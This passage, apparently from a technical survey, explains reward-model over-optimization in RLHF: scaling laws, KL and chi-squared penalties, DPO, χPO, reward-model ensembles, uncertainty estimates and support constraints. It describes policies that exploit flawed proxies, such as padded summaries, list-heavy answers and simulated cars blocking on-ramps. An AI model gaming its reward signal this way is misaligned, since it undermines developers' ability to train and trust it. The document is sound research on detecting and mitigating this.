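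The best-of-N curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β). The gold reward there is α²/(4β). If α is 0.6 and β is 0.12, the gold reward peaks at 0.75 when d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples. It falls back to 0 at d = 5, and beyond that the answers are worse than the starting model's. A better reward model with a β of 0.06 would double the peak gold reward to 1.5, but reaching it would take a KL divergence of 25 and about 200 billion samples.

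The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is very sensitive to β. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at a KL divergence of 20 and a gold reward of 1.8. Lowering β by a fifth moves it to a KL divergence of 70 and a gold reward of 2.7. The formula can't be right close to the starting model, because the curve's slope is infinite there.

Gao and colleagues also used the second formula to predict the effect of fresh labels. If a developer covers a total distance d in k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula applies to k steps of length d/k. The final gold reward is then βd log k higher than with one round, provided that α and β stay the same and the distances add up. Going from two rounds to four should therefore help as much as going from one to two. In the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues, gains levelled off after three rounds,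 so these assumptions probably fail early.

### Larger reward models and more data

β fell roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, while α hardly changed for reinforcement learning. A larger reward model therefore mainly delays the decline and makes it less steep.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but training on 8,000 different ones did. Above that threshold, more data raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimization, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

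They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. This seems to conflict with the result described earlier, in which adversarial training made reward models more robust while barely changing their held-out accuracy. The results may differ because adversarial training adds a different kind of answer to the training data, while the reward models compared here all learned from the same kind.

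Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose the missing formula for how gold reward depends on the amount of data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the N that gave the highest gold reward. This peak reward grew with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for growth with √M. Growth with log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain, but the returns from more data clearly diminish fast.

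They also prove an upper limit on the gain in gold reward in a simplified model:

gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference can't raise this limit. Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore increases the useful KL divergence by only about log 10, or 2.3. The simplified model gives every answer an independent reward, so comparisons provide no information about answers outside the data, whereas real reward models generalize to new answers, sometimes wrongly. The limit also levels off instead of falling, so it doesn't explain why too much optimization makes answers worse.

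### The KL penalty as early stopping

The curves above come from training without a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues separately varied the penalty's strength. A stronger penalty made training settle closer to the starting model, but at any given KL divergence the gold reward was the same as without a penalty. They describe the effect as "akin to early stopping". The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, so it widened the gap between proxy and gold reward.

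This makes sense because the penalty doesn't correct the proxy. In theory, weakening the penalty moves the best policy along a fixed path from the reference towards the answers with the highest proxy scores. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on the training settings. Even without the penalty, their algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), restrains each update, which slows the drift from the starting model.

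Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, work out exactly how much reward the best policy gains. For a penalty of strength λ, this policy satisfies

log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) = r(y)/λ − log Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Averaging the left side over answers from π gives KL(π‖π_ref), and averaging it over answers from the reference gives −KL(π_ref‖π). Subtracting one average from the other gives

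E_π[r] − E_ref[r] = λ [ KL(π‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π) ]

The paper presents this as disproving the earlier view that reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence. However, if rewards are normally distributed under the reference model, the new formula reduces to exactly σ√(2·KL), so square-root growth is a special case of the formula.

As with the dialogue bots, a reward model that overrates an answer by 1 multiplies the answer's odds by e^(1/λ), where λ is the weight on the KL penalty. That factor is about 7 when λ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1, so an error that is harmless under a strong penalty can be disastrous under a weak one.

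Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compared real training methods with this limit on a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-N came close to the limit at every KL divergence, while PPO and a related algorithm, GRPO, gained much less reward for the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues had likewise found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N. When they compared the methods at the same proxy reward, the gold rewards looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. They concluded that KL is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimize, because a model can move a long way in directions that don't affect the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behavior.

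### A small KL divergence with poor coverage

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y), while the coverage coefficient C averages the ratio itself. Suppose a policy always gives an answer that the reference gives once in 10,000 draws. Its coverage coefficient is 10,000, but its KL divergence is log 10,000, or about 9.2, which is within the range that Gao and colleagues reached with best-of-N.

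The two measures differ even more when the policy gives the rare answer only sometimes. If it does so 10% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference, the KL divergence is 0.6, but the coverage coefficient C is about 100. In general, C is at least e^KL and has no upper limit for a given KL divergence. Since the earlier bound on reward error depends on C, a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the reward model is still accurate.

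### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no KL

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

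The proof constructs a policy that usually behaves like the reference but occasionally gives an answer with an enormous proxy reward:

1. Choose a high threshold t and take all answers with a proxy reward above it. Let q be their total probability under the reference.
2. Raise their total probability to c/t. Each is worth more than t, so together they add roughly c or more to the average proxy reward.
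3. The KL divergence is now about (c/t) · log( (c/t)/q ). For a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence can be made as small as desired by choosing t large enough.

Suppose q is 1/t³ and we want to raise the average proxy reward by at least 100. When t is a million, the policy gives one of the extreme answers once in 10,000 draws, and the KL divergence is about 0.003. When t is a billion, the divergence falls to about 0.000005. If q were e^(−t) instead, the same construction would give a KL divergence of about 100, however large t was.

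The policy's true quality hardly changes, because 9,999 answers in 10,000 are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true reward is light-tailed, the policy's average true reward rises no higher than the reference policy's as the KL divergence between them approaches zero. They also prove that weakening the KL penalty makes average true reward grow without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit.

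The theorem proves that bad policies exist but doesn't show that training would find one. In the example, the reference model gives an answer with a reward over a million once in 10^18 draws, so training would almost never encounter one. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training unfolds, and they expect bad policies to be more likely if developers fix the KL divergence in advance. With the KL divergence fixed and the proxy reward already very high, a model can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its other answers.

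One test of whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores used a model with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. Each model scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts that a chat model had written from random openings. The scores for the chat model's texts looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random strings. Starling's scores for random strings had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the evidence was inconclusive about whether the tail was heavy in the technical sense.

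Kwa and colleagues also searched for token strings that Starling would score highly. A policy that gave the best string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 but would raise average reward by only about 0.02. In the theorem's exploit, by contrast, a small KL divergence produces a large gain in reward. They didn't search every possible string, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed too.

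If these tails are typical, heavy-tailed error probably doesn't cause the gold reward to fall in ordinary training. A more likely cause is that errors depend on features of the answer, such as its length.

Penalizing the coverage coefficient would prevent the exploit in the example, where C is about 10 billion even though the KL divergence is 0.003. For any policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the rise in average proxy reward to

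√( Var_ref(r̂) · (C − 1) )

so a limit on C also limits the rise if the proxy's variance under the reference is finite. The quantity C − 1 is known as the chi-squared divergence, χ². Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove similar limits for a family of measures called Rényi divergences, one of which equals log C. They tested these penalties on artificially heavy-tailed rewards and on attacks that exploit particular tokens. In both cases, the higher-order penalties kept proxy and gold reward closer together than KL did.

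### Direct preference optimization

Many developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the recorded comparisons alone. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β, rearranged to give the reward:

r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. Putting the rest into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss for each comparison between a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻:

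−log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ) )

In DPO, the language model is its own reward model, with an implicit reward of β log(π/π_ref). Training uses no new answers or labels, which makes DPO the closest language-model counterpart to offline reinforcement learning.

DPO also over-optimizes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, this win rate rose and then fell. Under weak penalties, it often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, while the largest showed little or no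 over-optimization with IPO.

The reinforcement-learning formula from 2022 fitted these win rates with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The best-of-N formula, which is quadratic in d, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The rise and fall therefore extends to DPO, but the results don't favor either formula.

Over-optimization can occur here even though the training never scores an unfamiliar answer, because the loss depends only on the probabilities of recorded answers. The loss can decrease while the preferred and rejected answers both become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further. The probability they lose must go to other answers, about which the data may contain no information. Rafailov and colleagues also found that, among models of the same size, how well a model's implicit reward ranked held-out pairs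 had almost no relation to the quality of its summaries.

### Changing the formula to penalize large ratios

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues blame the logarithm in DPO's implicit reward. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), writes z for π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) and replaces log z with

φ(z) = z + log z

χPO also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards to a fixed range. Suppose β is 0.1 and the training data implies that one answer deserves 1 more unit of reward than another. If the worse answer keeps its original probability, DPO has to make the better one about 22,000 times as likely as before, because the natural log of that ratio must equal 1/β, or 10. χPO has to make it only about 9 times as likely.

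The new formula corresponds to a different penalty. Huang and colleagues prove that the policy χPO learns is also the policy that maximizes its own implicit reward minus βC/2 and minus β times the KL divergence. The term βC/2 provides pessimism. By the earlier bound, the average reward error under a policy is at most √C · ε, where ε is the error on the reference's answers. For any positive β, this is at most βC/2 + ε²/(2β), so

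E_π[r̂] − βC/2 ≤ E_π[r] + ε²/(2β)

The last term is the same for every policy, so the penalized score is a lower bound on true reward, up to a constant. A KL penalty can't give this guarantee for every policy, because C can be huge when the KL divergence is small. χPO keeps the log term because a pure chi-squared penalty can push an answer's probability to exactly zero, and then the substitution behind DPO no longer works.

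The difference matters in the earlier example with 100 comparisons, where neither rare answer appears in the data and the learned reward swaps their values. With β = 0.1, DPO gives the worthless answer 60% of the time and earns an average true reward of 0.20, which is worse than the reference's 0.255. χPO, using the same wrong reward, gives the worthless answer 3% of the time and earns 0.47. Always giving the safe answer would earn 0.5. DPO does better with a stronger penalty, but its highest average true reward for any β is about 0.42.

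Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can compete with any policy that the data covers well, which is the guarantee that pessimism gives in offline reinforcement learning. The best β depends on how well the data covers that policy, which developers don't know. The bound also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

They compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's summaries to a baseline. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

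| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, with β at 0.05 and one epoch, χPO and DPO did about equally well. A poor choice of β or too much training harms χPO far less. Part of this advantage comes from comparing the methods at the same β, which restrains χPO more because it adds a penalty to DPO's. With the larger β, χPO still got worse between two and four epochs, so it reduces over-optimization but doesn't eliminate it.

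### Penalizing unfamiliar states

A penalty on single answers may not be enough for an agent whose actions affect what happens next. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore apply the chi-squared divergence to the states and actions a policy visits over time. They consider any proxy, learned or hand-written, that has a correlation of ρ with the true reward while a base policy is acting. For any new policy, they prove that

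true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) )

where both gains are relative to the base policy and measured in standard deviations of the respective reward. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the proxy has gained 2 standard deviations. If χ² is 9, the true reward has risen by at least 0.25 standard deviations. If χ² is 25, the bound is −1.25, so the new policy could be worse than the base policy.

The theorem suggests maximizing the proxy minus a multiple of √χ², with a smaller multiple when the correlation is stronger. The χ² divergence is hard to calculate directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a network to tell the two policies' behavior apart and estimate the divergence from its output.

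They tested the method in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a small grid world with a tomato-watering robot. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short journeys. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast but left other cars stuck. In a fifth test, on RLHF, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one served as the proxy. The table shows the true reward each method achieved at its best penalty strength.

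| Task | No penalty | Base policy | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, states and actions | χ², states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Grid world | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
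| RLHF | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as for actions | same as for actions |

On the insulin task, nearly all the improvement came from applying the penalty to states, and the choice between KL and chi-squared made little difference. A policy that gives slightly too little insulin at each step takes almost the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's glucose gradually rises far outside the healthy range. In the grid world, by contrast, chi-squared did much better than KL once the penalty covered states.

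For RLHF, the difference between 16.94 and 16.81 is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, so it is weak evidence that chi-squared is better. The table's results are also somewhat optimistic for every method, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength, which a developer with only a proxy couldn't do.

Laidlaw and colleagues call their work's resemblance to offline reinforcement learning superficial, because their agents, like the Atari agents with frozen reward models, have plenty of experience but a wrong reward. But the failure occurs in situations that are rare under the base policy, and the bound contains the same coverage term. The comparison therefore depends on where the proxy goes wrong, regardless of whether the cause is missing data or a badly chosen measure.

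The distinction between actions and states doesn't matter for a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, since the whole answer is a single action. It will matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools, where one unusual action can lead to a long series of unfamiliar states.

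## Reward-model ensembles and support limits for language models

KL and chi-squared penalties depend on how far a policy has moved from its reference model, not on which answers the reward model learned from. Two answers that are equally rare under the reference model receive the same penalty, even if the reward model's training data contains many answers like one of them and none like the other. Offline reinforcement learning has two remedies that take the training data into account, uncertainty penalties and support constraints, and researchers have adapted both to language models.

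### Combining several reward models

The most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty is to train an ensemble, which is a group of reward models for the same task, and measure how much their scores differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores R₁, …, R_k of an answer into one reward:

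Mean: (1/k) Σ Rᵢ

Minimum: min Rᵢ

Variance penalty: mean − λ · variance

Suppose five reward models score one answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all five score another answer 1.5. Averaging the scores ranks the first answer higher, by 2 to 1.5, because a single model rates it far above the others. Taking the minimum ranks the second answer higher, by 1.5 to 1. The first answer's scores have a variance of 4, so with λ = 0.5 the variance penalty reduces its reward from 2 to 0, below the second answer's 1.5.

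Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models. Their language model had 1.4 billion parameters, their proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. Each ensemble contained five proxies trained on the same comparisons and differing only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In some experiments, the team also flipped 25% of the labels, since human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

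The best-of-N experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. For the 44-million-parameter proxies, all three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) ended with a higher gold reward than a single proxy did on average, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

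Reinforcement learning was a harder test. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum or penalizing its variance reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented over-optimization while barely reducing gold reward. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably hurt performance. By the earlier formula, with a weight of 0.01, overrating an answer by 1 multiplies its odds by e^100 under full optimization, so the penalty can't have provided much protection by itself.

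The team also tracked the variance of the proxies' scores during training. With noisy labels, it rose about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized the mean score, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had therefore moved towards answers on which the proxies disagreed. Ensembles of four and five proxies worked about equally well, and noticeably better than ensembles of three.

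Scores from different reward models may also not be comparable. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt doesn't change its predicted preferences, so each model can have a different offset. If one model scores two answers 5 and 4, and another scores them 0 and 2, the minimum always comes from the second model and the first has no influence. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

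### Reward models that make the same mistakes

An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained model would not differ enough. They pretrained five T5 language models with different random seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

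The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data from the training distribution. At the largest size, their accuracy on comparisons of Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more on answers selected by best-of-N sampling. When one reward model picked the best answer, models built on the same pretrained copy rated that answer higher than models built on other copies did. Two reward models from different pretrained copies disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

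The team therefore compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. In a finetune ensemble, which Coste and colleagues also used, all members are finetuned from the same pretrained model. In a pretrain ensemble, each member is finetuned from a separately pretrained model. The team tested best-of-N sampling on Reddit summaries, using the largest reward models and averaging the scores of each ensemble's members. The selected summaries beat the starting model's 90% of the time with a pretrain ensemble, 87.3% with a finetune ensemble and 85.3% with a single reward model. A still larger T5 reward model judged these comparisons.

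Under reinforcement learning, the larger T5 model's score often fell while the training reward rose. This happened most often with single reward models, in many cases with finetune ensembles, and with pretrain ensembles only at the smallest size. A second evaluator, a prompted PaLM 2 model not trained on the preference data, detected more over-optimization. The T5 model was trained on the same data as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors.

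In the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, the rule for combining reward models' scores mattered less than in those by Coste and colleagues. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum generally did worse than the alternatives. The two teams used different models and data, and Eisenstein and colleagues trained on real human preferences for two of their three tasks, so comparing the results doesn't show why the rule mattered less.

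Eisenstein and colleagues also found habits that even pretrain ensembles rewarded:

- A dialogue assistant began to answer in lists. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data, but about 50% of the answers after training.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

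The longer summaries exaggerate a slight preference for length in the data. The lists are harder to explain from the labels, because lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but underestimate it far from the data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

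### One formula for the three rules

Coste and colleagues present their three rules as separate methods, and developers have to set λ by hand. In June 2026, Hahami and colleagues showed that one formula connects all three rules. They treat an answer's reward as a probability distribution p instead of a single number. With an ensemble of ten, each member's score has probability 1/10.

They then imagine an adversary that replaces p with another distribution Q to make the answer look as bad as possible. The adversary pays a cost for departing from p, so the pessimistic reward is

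r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q‖p) }

The adversary does best by multiplying the probability of each reward r by e^(−r/β) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. This shifts weight towards low rewards. Putting the result back into the first formula gives

r̃ = −β log E_p[ e^(−r/β) ]

As β grows, r̃ approaches the mean because departures from p are penalized more heavily, and as β shrinks toward zero, r̃ approaches the lowest score because the adversary can put all its weight there. If p is normal, r̃ is exactly the mean minus variance/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, the variance penalty keeps only the first two terms of an infinite series, and the omitted terms depend on features such as skewness.

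Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 5 and two score it 0.

| Scores | β | Mean | Minimum | Exact pessimistic value | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight 5s, two 0s | 10 | 4 | 0 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| Eight 5s, two 0s | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.44 |
| Ten 5s | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When β is 0.5, the adversary puts almost all its weight on the two zeros. The expected reward is then close to 0, and the penalty for raising the zeros' share from one fifth to nearly one is 0.5 × log 5, or 0.80. The normal approximation subtracts a variance of 4.44 from the mean and gives −0.44, which is below every member's score. That variance comes from dividing the sum of squared deviations by nine, the usual correction for a small sample. Coste and colleagues divide by the number of members, which would give a variance of 4 and a reward of exactly 0. At β = 0.25, their version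 gives −4, which is also below every score, while the exact value is 0.40.

Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the normal approximation as the default for small ensembles, because the finer shape of the distribution is hard to infer from a few scores. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71%.

The formula is pessimistic because it assumes an adversary, so it doesn't show that pessimism is the right response to uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues also use Bayesian reasoning to derive an optimistic version, which reverses the signs to get r̃ = β log E_p[e^(r/β)]. In the example with β = 0.5, this gives 4.89, above the mean. The reason to prefer pessimism is that we expect an optimizer to seek out overrated answers.

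Hahami and colleagues also suggest using the same β here as in the KL penalty, which would leave no λ to tune, but they acknowledge that the two βs have different roles and need not be equal. Their paper is theoretical, and they don't train a model to test the suggested value. With the KL weight of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, λ would be 50, but they set λ to 0.1 in one of their reinforcement-learning experiments.

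### Why agreement can be misleading

If the answer in the table's last row is really worth 0, no value of β will reveal the mistake. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this limit applies to any method that uses only the ensemble's scores. Each member's score is q + eᵢ, where q is the answer's true quality and eᵢ is that member's error. Adding any amount h to the quality and subtracting h from every error leaves all the scores unchanged. Ten scores of 5 therefore fit an answer worth 0 with every error equal to 5 just as well as an answer worth 5 with no errors. Telling the two apart requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

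Partly shared errors limit what a larger ensemble can achieve. If the errors of J members have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging the scores reduces the error variance as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent members would. With ρ = 0.5, five members are worth 1.7 independent ones, a hundred are worth 1.98, and no number is worth more than 2.

Disagreement among ensemble members can be highest when their average is most reliable. Suppose five members each have an error variance of 1. If their errors are independent, the expected variance of their scores for an answer is 0.8, and the error variance of their mean is 0.2. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the expected variance of their scores falls to 0.08, but the error variance of their mean rises to 0.92. Low disagreement is therefore no reason to trust the score unless the errors are known to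 be mostly independent.

Afrin and Shihab also show that in best-of-N sampling, the chosen answer is on average at most 2√(2v log N) worse than the best of the N answers, if the mean's error has variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. With N = 1,000 and an error variance of 1 per member, the bound is 7.4 for a single reward model. With ρ = 0.5, it is 5.8 for five members and approaches 5.3 as more are added.

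An outside measure of quality has errors of its own. If a stronger model judges true quality, its random errors look exactly like errors shared by all the ensemble's members. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside judges make it possible to distinguish these two kinds of error, if the judges' errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. They recommend combining different kinds of checks, such as a program that verifies answers and a separate language model.

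### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Training several large reward models takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate uncertainty with less. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares the most common ones. Many approaches keep one pretrained language model and train several small scoring networks, called heads, on its internal representation of an answer. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested three linear heads in place of three full reward models and found that they reduced over-optimization compared with a single reward model. However, the heads share everything below the last layer, so the results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that they will also share many errors.

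Bayesian methods start from a probability distribution over the reward model's weights. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum w·z, where z is the vector that the language model produces for an answer. If the covariance matrix Σ describes the uncertainty about w that remains after training, the variance of the reward is zᵀΣz, which is large when z points in a direction that the training data covers poorly. Computing it takes only one run of the language model per answer. But the variance depends on the answer only through z, so if the language model represents a strange answer and a familiar one by nearly the same vector, the strange answer will get a similarly low variance.

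*Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang et al., 2024) also estimates uncertainty from the last layer and trains the policy on unfavorable rewards within the range of uncertainty. It reports that this reduced over-optimization on dialogue and summarization in an evaluation with human judges.

Other reward models predict a mean and a variance for each answer. The predicted variance mainly reflects disagreement among annotators, which more data won't remove, whereas extrapolation error comes from missing data. The variance can therefore be small for an answer far from the data and large for one that is common in the data but controversial. Some distributional reward models predict the whole range of possible rewards, so that the policy can maximize a low percentile.

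*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction to calibrate the width of a reward model's error ranges on held-out examples. During training, answers with wide ranges have less influence on the policy. Standard conformal guarantees assume that new answers resemble the held-out ones, and optimization can break this assumption.

*RewardUQ* finds that the size and starting point of the underlying language model matter more than the choice among these methods. Most earlier studies would probably have done better to start from a model already tuned to judge answers. The paper evaluates accuracy and calibration on recorded comparisons, so it doesn't establish which method best withstands optimization.

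All these penalties work only if the estimated uncertainty is large where the reward is badly wrong. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) explicitly assumes that the average error is at most some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. Errors that all the estimators share violate this assumption. Singha's method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests on grid worlds and simulated robots.

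### Giving unsupported words the lowest value

A support constraint does not require estimating the size of the error, because it depends only on whether the data contains a choice. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. Its method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), restricts the policy to choices found in the answers used to train the reward model.

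As in the dialogue experiments, the text so far is the state and the next token (a word or part of a word) is the action. The reward model scores only complete answers.

Let π_data(a|s) be the probability that the next token is a in the reward model's training answers, given the text so far. BSPO trains a critic with a modified update:

Q(s,a) ← r(s,a) + γ E_{a′~π}[ Q(s′,a′) ], if π_data(a|s) > 0

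Q(s,a) ← Q_min, otherwise

The first line is the ordinary update for evaluating the current policy π. The second gives every unsupported token the lowest value any answer could have. Batch-constrained Q-learning stops the policy from choosing an unrecorded action, whereas BSPO lets the policy choose one but discourages it by assigning this low value.

Suppose that after some word the policy continues with a supported token 90% of the time and an unsupported one 10% of the time. The supported continuation is worth 6, and the reward model wrongly gives the unsupported one 9. Ignoring the discount factor, the ordinary update values the position at 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 9 = 6.3, so training pushes the policy towards the unsupported token. With Q_min = −15, BSPO values the position at 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 15 = 3.9. As the policy learns to avoid the unsupported token, this value rises to 6.

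Dai and colleagues prove that this works in general. Repeated updates settle on one set of values, because each round shrinks any difference between two sets of estimates by at least the factor γ. Every supported token has a value of at least Q_min, so a policy that picks the highest value can choose only supported tokens. Once it does, the updates give those tokens the same values as ordinary training would. The policy then improves until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

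This differs from a KL penalty, which applies to any change in the policy's probabilities, even between two familiar answers, and from an ensemble penalty, which can lower the reward of a familiar answer if the members score it differently. However, "best" here means best according to the reward model, so if the reward model overrates answers built entirely from supported tokens, BSPO will still train the policy toward them.

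### A reward model with two outputs

BSPO has to estimate π_data, since no dataset contains every possible text so far. A standard reward model is a language model whose next-token output the developers have replaced with a score. Dai and colleagues keep both outputs in a model they call ScoreLM. For each comparison, it minimizes

−log σ( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) ) − α · (log-probability of the recorded tokens)

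The first term is the usual preference loss, and the second trains the other output to predict the text of the training answers. The value of α was 0.01. ScoreLM ranked held-out answers about as accurately as a standard reward model. Because both outputs share one network, predicting the text added almost no computation to training.

The team then tested whether the proxy reward model is less accurate on answers that contain unsupported tokens. They paired each answer from ordinary reinforcement learning with the starting model's answer to the same prompt, and used a larger reward model as the gold standard. In the main run, the proxy agreed with the gold standard on 75.91% of pairs when the new answer contained only supported tokens, which was close to the proxy's accuracy on held-out data. When the new answer contained unsupported tokens, agreement fell to 58.10%, not far above the 50%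 expected from guessing.

Two further runs gave 71.56% against 62.25%, and 74.81% against 59.01%. The gap was in the same direction in both, but it was largest in the main run. Unsupported answers also became more common during training, so part of the gap may come from stronger optimization against the proxy rather than from the unfamiliar tokens.

### Comparison with KL penalties and ensembles

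Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B against proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They compared BSPO with ordinary PPO, PPO with a KL penalty, a method that holds the proxy reward below a preset level, and ensembles that used the minimum or the variance penalty. Most methods over-optimized. With BSPO, proxy and gold reward both rose throughout training at all three proxy sizes, and it reached the highest final gold reward of any method.

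Across different strengths of the KL penalty, the gold reward rose consistently only close to the starting model, Alpaca-7B. BSPO moved further away in KL divergence without a decline in gold reward. This would be expected if the region covered by the reward model's training data doesn't match the region around the starting model. The training answers came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, so they need not resemble Alpaca-7B's answers. The dialogue bots' KL penalty had a similar mismatch.

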